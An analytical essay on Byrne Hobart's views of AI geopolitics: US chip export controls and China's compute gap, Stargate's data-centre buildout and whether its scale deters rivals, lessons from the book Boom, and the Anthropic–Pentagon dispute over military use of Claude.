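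Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market when ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia has since left licensed sales of that generation out of its forecasts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

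This supports Huang's warning that Nvidia would lose the market, but it is weaker evidence that the controls caused the loss. China set ambitious targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls. When the US reopened sales in 2026, Beijing itself restricted imports. Perhaps it had learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers, or it would have protected its own chipmakers anyway. Market share is also a weak measure of quality when the government limits the competition.

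China has found it much harder to make chips as good as Nvidia's. ICLE recounts how Huawei surprised Washington in 2023 with a phone whose processor SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process, when TSMC had already reached 3 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer processes, which fit more transistors into the same area. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argued that Huawei's plans for better chips had stalled, probably at 7 nanometres.

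The main obstacle is lithography. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print a fine layer in several exposures on older equipment, a technique called multiple patterning. Each exposure can ruin chips. If each one spoiled 1% of the chips, 30 extra exposures would leave 74% usable. The trade publication Electronics360 reports that SMIC's yields, the share of chips that work, are falling as it moves to four exposures per layer, although Chinese toolmakers have made progress in etching and cleaning.

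The controls on the older machines have large gaps. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the US and its allies barred only particular Chinese companies from buying the advanced versions. In 2024, ASML sold most of its immersion systems, the best of the older type, to China. SMIC's progress so far is therefore partly due to these gaps.

Hobart's two observations favour different sides of this dispute. If American companies have a real advantage in hardware, the controls have something to protect, as Amodei believes. But critics expect restricted chips to get through anyway, which is likely if traders usually get around barriers. Neither observation implies that the US should tighten or relax the controls.

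### The hardware gap in late 2026

The American advantage in hardware has lasted. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so the constraint is chips. Huawei produces far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, but it casts doubt on the idea that Huawei can already replace Nvidia.

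Huawei has made more progress in serving users. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) that DeepSeek already runs a substantial part of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. Serving users is easier for a new chip than training because a company can divide the questions among many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. DeepSeek has also published the code, so other companies can move to Huawei more easily, which makes Chinese programmers less dependent on CUDA.

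### Why the gap between models is smaller

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the Horinger estimate would suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) compared downloadable models with the best closed models available to the public. Raschka put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the closed leaders, and the best downloadable American model about six months behind. The lag varies by skill, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a longer one in cybersecurity. The overall lag would also be longer if the comparison included the stronger models that the leading American companies have built but not released.

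A large gap in compute can become a short delay when effective compute grows quickly. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, and that companies quadruple the compute they use for training. A company's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with a fraction *r* of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after ln(1/*r*) ÷ ln(*g*) years, where *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The growth rates are rough assumptions based on the years up to 2024.

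| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Delay if only methods improve (*g* = 3) | Delay if compute also quadruples (*g* = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 3 months |
| 25% | 15 months | 7 months |
| 7% | 29 months | 13 months |

Even in the faster case, a follower with 7% of the leader's compute would be about 13 months behind. To be only three months behind, it would need about 54%, nearly eight times as much. Something other than compute must therefore be helping Chinese companies.

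The size of a data centre is a poor guide to the compute behind a single model. SpaceX owns the largest site but does not have the best model. American companies divide their chips between training, experiments and serving hundreds of millions of users, while a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one training run and may have rented more abroad.

Followers can also learn from leaders at little cost. They can read published research, skip experiments that others have already run, and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory* lists a 2026 report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million conversations with its models. Chip controls don't prevent distillation. The podcast Trivium China reported in July 2026 that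 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation after the release of Kimi K3. Beijing was reportedly discussing export controls of its own with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, which could affect how Chinese companies release their models.

Distillation makes a good model cheaper to build but does little to reduce the cost of running it for many people. If two countries have equally good models that need the same compute per task, the one with 7% of the other's compute can complete only 7% as many tasks. That limits how many customers its companies can serve, how many AI agents they can run, and how many experiments they can do for the next model. The hardware advantage that Hobart's summary mentions probably affects this capacity more than it affects benchmark scores, and it matters more as companies give AI longer jobs.

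## How national rivalry directs AI investment

American AI companies often justify their spending on data centres by the need to stay ahead of China. The best-known plan is Stargate, which OpenAI, the software company Oracle, SoftBank of Japan and the Abu Dhabi investment group MGX announced in January 2025. They said they would spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, and that this would "secure American leadership in AI".

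### Whether Stargate's size deters rivals

Hobart and Torenberg discussed the plan a week later, in the episode that also covered the fall in Nvidia's shares. The producers' summary describes the plan's scale as "potentially deterring competitors" and likens it to SoftBank's strategy of over-funding companies so that they dominate their markets, a comparison either man may have made. In the late 2010s SoftBank put billions into firms such as Uber and WeWork, partly in the hope that investors in smaller rivals would give up.

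An example with invented numbers shows when deterrence works. Suppose a network of data centres costs $50 billion. A company that builds alone earns $120 billion from it, but if two companies build, competition lowers prices and each earns $40 billion. Once the first has committed, the second would lose $10 billion by following, so it stays out. If demand grows until two builders can earn $70 billion each, the second builds too. A government that would pay $20 billion to avoid depending on a foreign supplier would build even at the $10 billion loss.

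Hobart made a related point in February 2025, when Goldstein (2025), in *How Bubbles Power Breakthroughs*, asked him for the most interesting thing he had learned from a company's earnings call. Hobart recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, telling investors that spending too little on AI was a bigger risk than spending too much. Hobart added that competitors listen to these calls, and he thought Microsoft saw a "winnable fight" if it took AI more seriously than anyone else. But he also thought Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said much the same that quarter. Such statements escalate the contest if both companies respond by spending more.

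That is roughly what happened after Stargate. Within eight months Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon were racing to build giant data centres of their own, according to Sherwood News' *Rising ambitions and skyrocketing costs*. In November 2026 SpaceX was planning to spend more than $74 billion on two more campuses, according to *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026). Doubts about Stargate's funding may have weakened any deterrent effect. Two days after Stargate was announced, *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* (Patel, Knuhtsen et al., 2025) noted Elon Musk's claim that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion.

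Hobart's own theory of bubbles gives another reason to doubt the deterrent. According to an unsigned digest of a November 2025 interview, he thinks the AI boom is useful because it gets a whole supply chain to expand at once. TSMC builds enough factories only if it believes in AI, and Nvidia cannot ship enough chips without those factories. A commitment like Stargate encourages suppliers to expand, and OpenAI's competitors can then buy from them too.

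The plan has not deterred China either. Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's chips while Chinese companies develop their own, much like the government in the example that accepts a loss for the sake of independence.

### What Stargate has built

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven American sites with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts (GW), roughly the peak electricity demand of New York City. Only the Abilene site was running, with about four of its eight buildings in use. The table adds later information from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, and from Thomas (2026) in the *Cleanview Newsletter*.

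| Site | Planned capacity, GW | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | 0.6 GW running in April; completion due by September |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Construction well under way in October; permit for a larger gas plant in November |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction in September |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Under construction in July, with no computing power online |
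| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundation work by April |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundation work by April |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Some land cleared by April |

If the builders finished Abilene on time, Stargate had about an eighth of its planned capacity running by the autumn. Most of the other sites are due at the end of 2028, just before the four-year deadline. OpenAI expanded the plans in August by leasing a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That campus would be larger than the seven sites combined.

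OpenAI has also dropped part of the project, a planned expansion of Abilene to 2.1 GW, and chose to put the extra capacity elsewhere, as it explained in TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft then took the neighbouring 0.9 GW site. Hobart commented on what appears to be the same site in March 2026, when Nvidia and the developer Crusoe were trying to interest Meta in it. He treated the search for a new tenant as a sign of how investors felt, and reasoned that the market works as long as every asset has a buyer. The episode fits poorly with the deterrence argument, since a competitor took the site OpenAI gave up.

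### National champions and the lessons of *Boom*

The January 2025 episode also covered how governments might support national champions, companies that a state favours to help them compete with foreign ones. The summary does not include Hobart's view on whether they should. Stargate is a mild case, because the US government is not among its initial investors, though Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund backs one of them, MGX. According to Fortune's *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle are collaborating to build Stargate* (2025), SoftBank's Masayoshi Son told Trump that the partners would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost the election, but Son may have been flattering him. The article also covers the objection that Stargate breaks antitrust law by making partners of competitors. According to the November 2025 digest, Hobart doubts that the world needs 50 general-purpose models near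 the frontier and expects many specialised models instead. His view counts against each country paying for its own version of OpenAI.

Hobart's main work on state-backed technology is *Boom* (2024), a book he wrote with Huber. It traces breakthroughs such as the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and Bitcoin to the forces that drive financial bubbles. In a bubble, each person takes an idea more seriously because others do, and money and talent briefly gather around it.

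Hobart explained to Goldstein how this applied to the Manhattan Project. Nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work, and the American government feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so it paid for several methods at once. If three methods each have a 40% chance of working, trying all three raises the chance of success to 78%, at three times the cost. The waste is worth it if coming second would be a disaster. Rivalry makes extravagant spending look prudent because it makes being late more harmful.

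The Apollo Moon programme shows how such spending can create an industry. In 1963 NASA bought 60% of the chips made in the United States. Hobart said it ordered more than it needed because it worried that Fairchild Semiconductor would run out of cash before the Apollo computer was complete. He put the programme's cost at a low single-digit percentage of GDP, but NASA's whole budget peaked below 1% of GDP.

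Neither the Manhattan Project nor the Apollo programme supports the idea that scale deters rivals. The Manhattan Project was secret, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war. Kennedy publicly announced the goal of a Moon landing, and the Soviet Union responded with a landing programme that failed for internal reasons. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near one, so fear of a rival can lead a government to spend heavily even when the rival is far behind.

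*It's So Over, We're So Back*, a review of Hobart and Huber's book in American Affairs, objects that the Manhattan Project and Apollo weren't bubbles, because the government planned them for defence and gave them fixed goals, whereas bubbles grow out of many private decisions. The reviewer adds that Hobart and Huber can tell good bubbles from bad ones only afterwards, which is little help to anyone deciding whether to invest now. The objection matters for AI because today's boom is mostly private, and investors have no agreed goal by which to judge when to stop.

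Hobart also thinks the US government was unusually capable from the 1930s to the 1970s, because during the Depression it was almost the only employer hiring ambitious people. AI companies now employ many of the people a Manhattan Project for AI would need. His account is therefore a reason to doubt that Washington could run one, although he doesn't draw that conclusion.

Hobart told McGillis in *Bubbles and Innovation* that he and Huber had tried "to not spend a ton of time on AI". It appears at the end of their book among candidates for the next bubble. He did not mention China in either interview. His closest remark to the subject of national rivalry was that the aircraft maker Lockheed designed quickly during the Cold War so that the Soviet Union could never get several years ahead.

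### Who pays for global disorder

In *America Has a Comparative Advantage in Handling Global Disorder*, published in The Diff in March 2026, Hobart considered which countries suffer most when world trade becomes less secure. He started with the work of Peter Zeihan, who explains national power by resources, shipping lanes, population and defensible borders. Zeihan had argued in the 2010s that once the United States produced enough energy of its own, it would no longer need to protect world trade, which would then shrink. Hobart thinks events have partly supported this, but he gives more weight to individual leaders. He was writing after strikes on the leaders of Venezuela and Iran, when oil for early delivery cost $107 a barrel.

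Hobart argues that some states benefit from disorder. Iran needs a high oil price, so it gains from threats to shipping as long as they aren't carried out. He thinks the United States has "its own version of pariah-state economics". Trade equals 27% of American GDP, against 57% for the next nine largest economies. The country exports more energy than it imports, and petrol takes only about 2% of consumer spending. Foreign borrowers with dollar debts hoard dollars in a crisis, which pushes up the currency's value. Hobart thinks American shares might fall fast at first, but that the country would hold up better than others over time.

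Hobart calls it "far from a positive development" that the country with the biggest military and an improvised foreign policy bears the smallest relative share of the economic consequences. A government that expects others to bear the consequences of its mistakes has less reason to avoid them.

Hobart's trade figure is least reliable for chips, Taiwan and TSMC, none of which his essay mentions. A share of GDP measures how much a country trades, not how much it would lose if one import stopped. In another invented example, imported chips cost 1% of GDP, and industries producing 10% of GDP cannot work without them. If a tenth of the supply disappears and buyers can manage without it, the country loses about 0.1% of GDP. If the whole supply disappears and nothing can replace it, the loss approaches 10%.

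Rare earths are a small import with no ready substitute. Waters writes in *A Perfect Storm* that the F-35 fighter depends on heavy rare earths that China refines, so Beijing can slow production in Texas by refusing an export licence. Harrell's *American Power* lists several Trump administration efforts to reduce this kind of leverage. Hobart notes in passing that rare earths are an exception to China's lack of resources, but he doesn't count them against the American advantage.

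Losing TSMC could set American AI back further than Chinese AI, because American companies rely on TSMC for most of their AI chips, while export controls have already forced Chinese companies to manage with fewer. Hobart claimed only that the United States would suffer less than other countries overall. That might still be true, but it would do little to reassure AI investors.

His argument about energy applies better to AI. Thomas reports that the Shackelford County campus has a permit for 620 gas engines, and that data centres in Texas now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power. A crisis in the Gulf would probably raise electricity costs less in Texas than in Asian countries that import their fuel. Stargate's funding is more exposed to such a crisis, because MGX depends on Abu Dhabi's wealth and SoftBank is based in Japan, which imports nearly all its oil.

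### The partial veto of safety-minded researchers

In the same issue, Hobart argued that concern about safety gives researchers a "partial veto" over how AI is used, even by the US government. People who worried about AI safety took AI seriously before most others did, so they make up a large share of the scarce researchers AI companies need. A company that puts revenue ahead of safety risks losing them. Hobart cited OpenAI's head of robotics, who was leaving over the company's deal with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He allowed that the government could override this veto by nationalising the companies and drafting their staff, as President Truman once threatened to do with striking railway workers.

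Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Claude was the only frontier system known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*. In January 2026 a Pentagon memo required new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", according to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

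On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to meet the department's demands, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If it refused, he might declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in their government work. He also threatened to force Anthropic to comply by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private production. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* pointed out that the two threats contradict each other. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, though the official designation was much narrower than the one Hegseth first announced, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously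 Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

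Anthropic had a partial veto. It withheld its own model from two uses, but could not stop the Pentagon from going to other suppliers. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and its head of robotics could only leave. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in March that rival models might need months to come close to Claude in warfare, and that Anthropic could lose tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the coming years. Going without Claude therefore hurts the Pentagon less as other models improve, while Anthropic's lost contract revenue keeps growing.

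It's less clear that Anthropic refused because talent is scarce. Its leaders may have feared losing staff, or they may have believed in the two exceptions, and the refusal would look the same from outside. The appeals ruling also gives the government a response to the veto Hobart describes. If a company's influence over its model is a security risk, the Pentagon can treat safety-minded staff as a reason to choose another supplier.

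Nationalisation might not settle the matter either. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, Hallard raises the problem of tacit knowledge, which employees have never written down. An official can hardly tell whether a conscripted researcher is trying, whereas it is easy to see whether a conscripted train driver is moving the train.

### Hobart and the race framing

Companies have profited from describing AI as a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese ambitions while pushing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won lucrative government contracts. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The AI Now Institute argues that the race framing makes any restraint on AI companies look unpatriotic, and that promoting national monopolies does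 not necessarily make a country more competitive.

Hobart's arguments fit poorly with the idea of an AI race between countries. The "winnable fight" he described was between companies. His essay on disorder is about which country loses least, and no country wins. The partial veto means that the United States doesn't act as a single competitor, since its government and its AI companies can want different things.

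In these writings and interviews, Hobart neither endorses nor rejects the idea that the US and China are in an AI race. Mostly he asks what people do with their money and careers when they believe they are in a contest. In his account of bubbles, a shared belief can lead people to fund something real even if the belief is partly wrong, as fear of a German bomb led the US to fund the Manhattan Project.

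Fear of China could affect AI investment most in a crash. According to the November 2025 digest, Hobart's main worry is that institutional investors would abandon AI after a bust and progress would stop for lack of money. A government that feared China might keep buying anyway, as NASA did from Fairchild, which would make public money more important to AI as private money became scarce. Hobart hasn't made this argument himself, but it follows from his history of Apollo.
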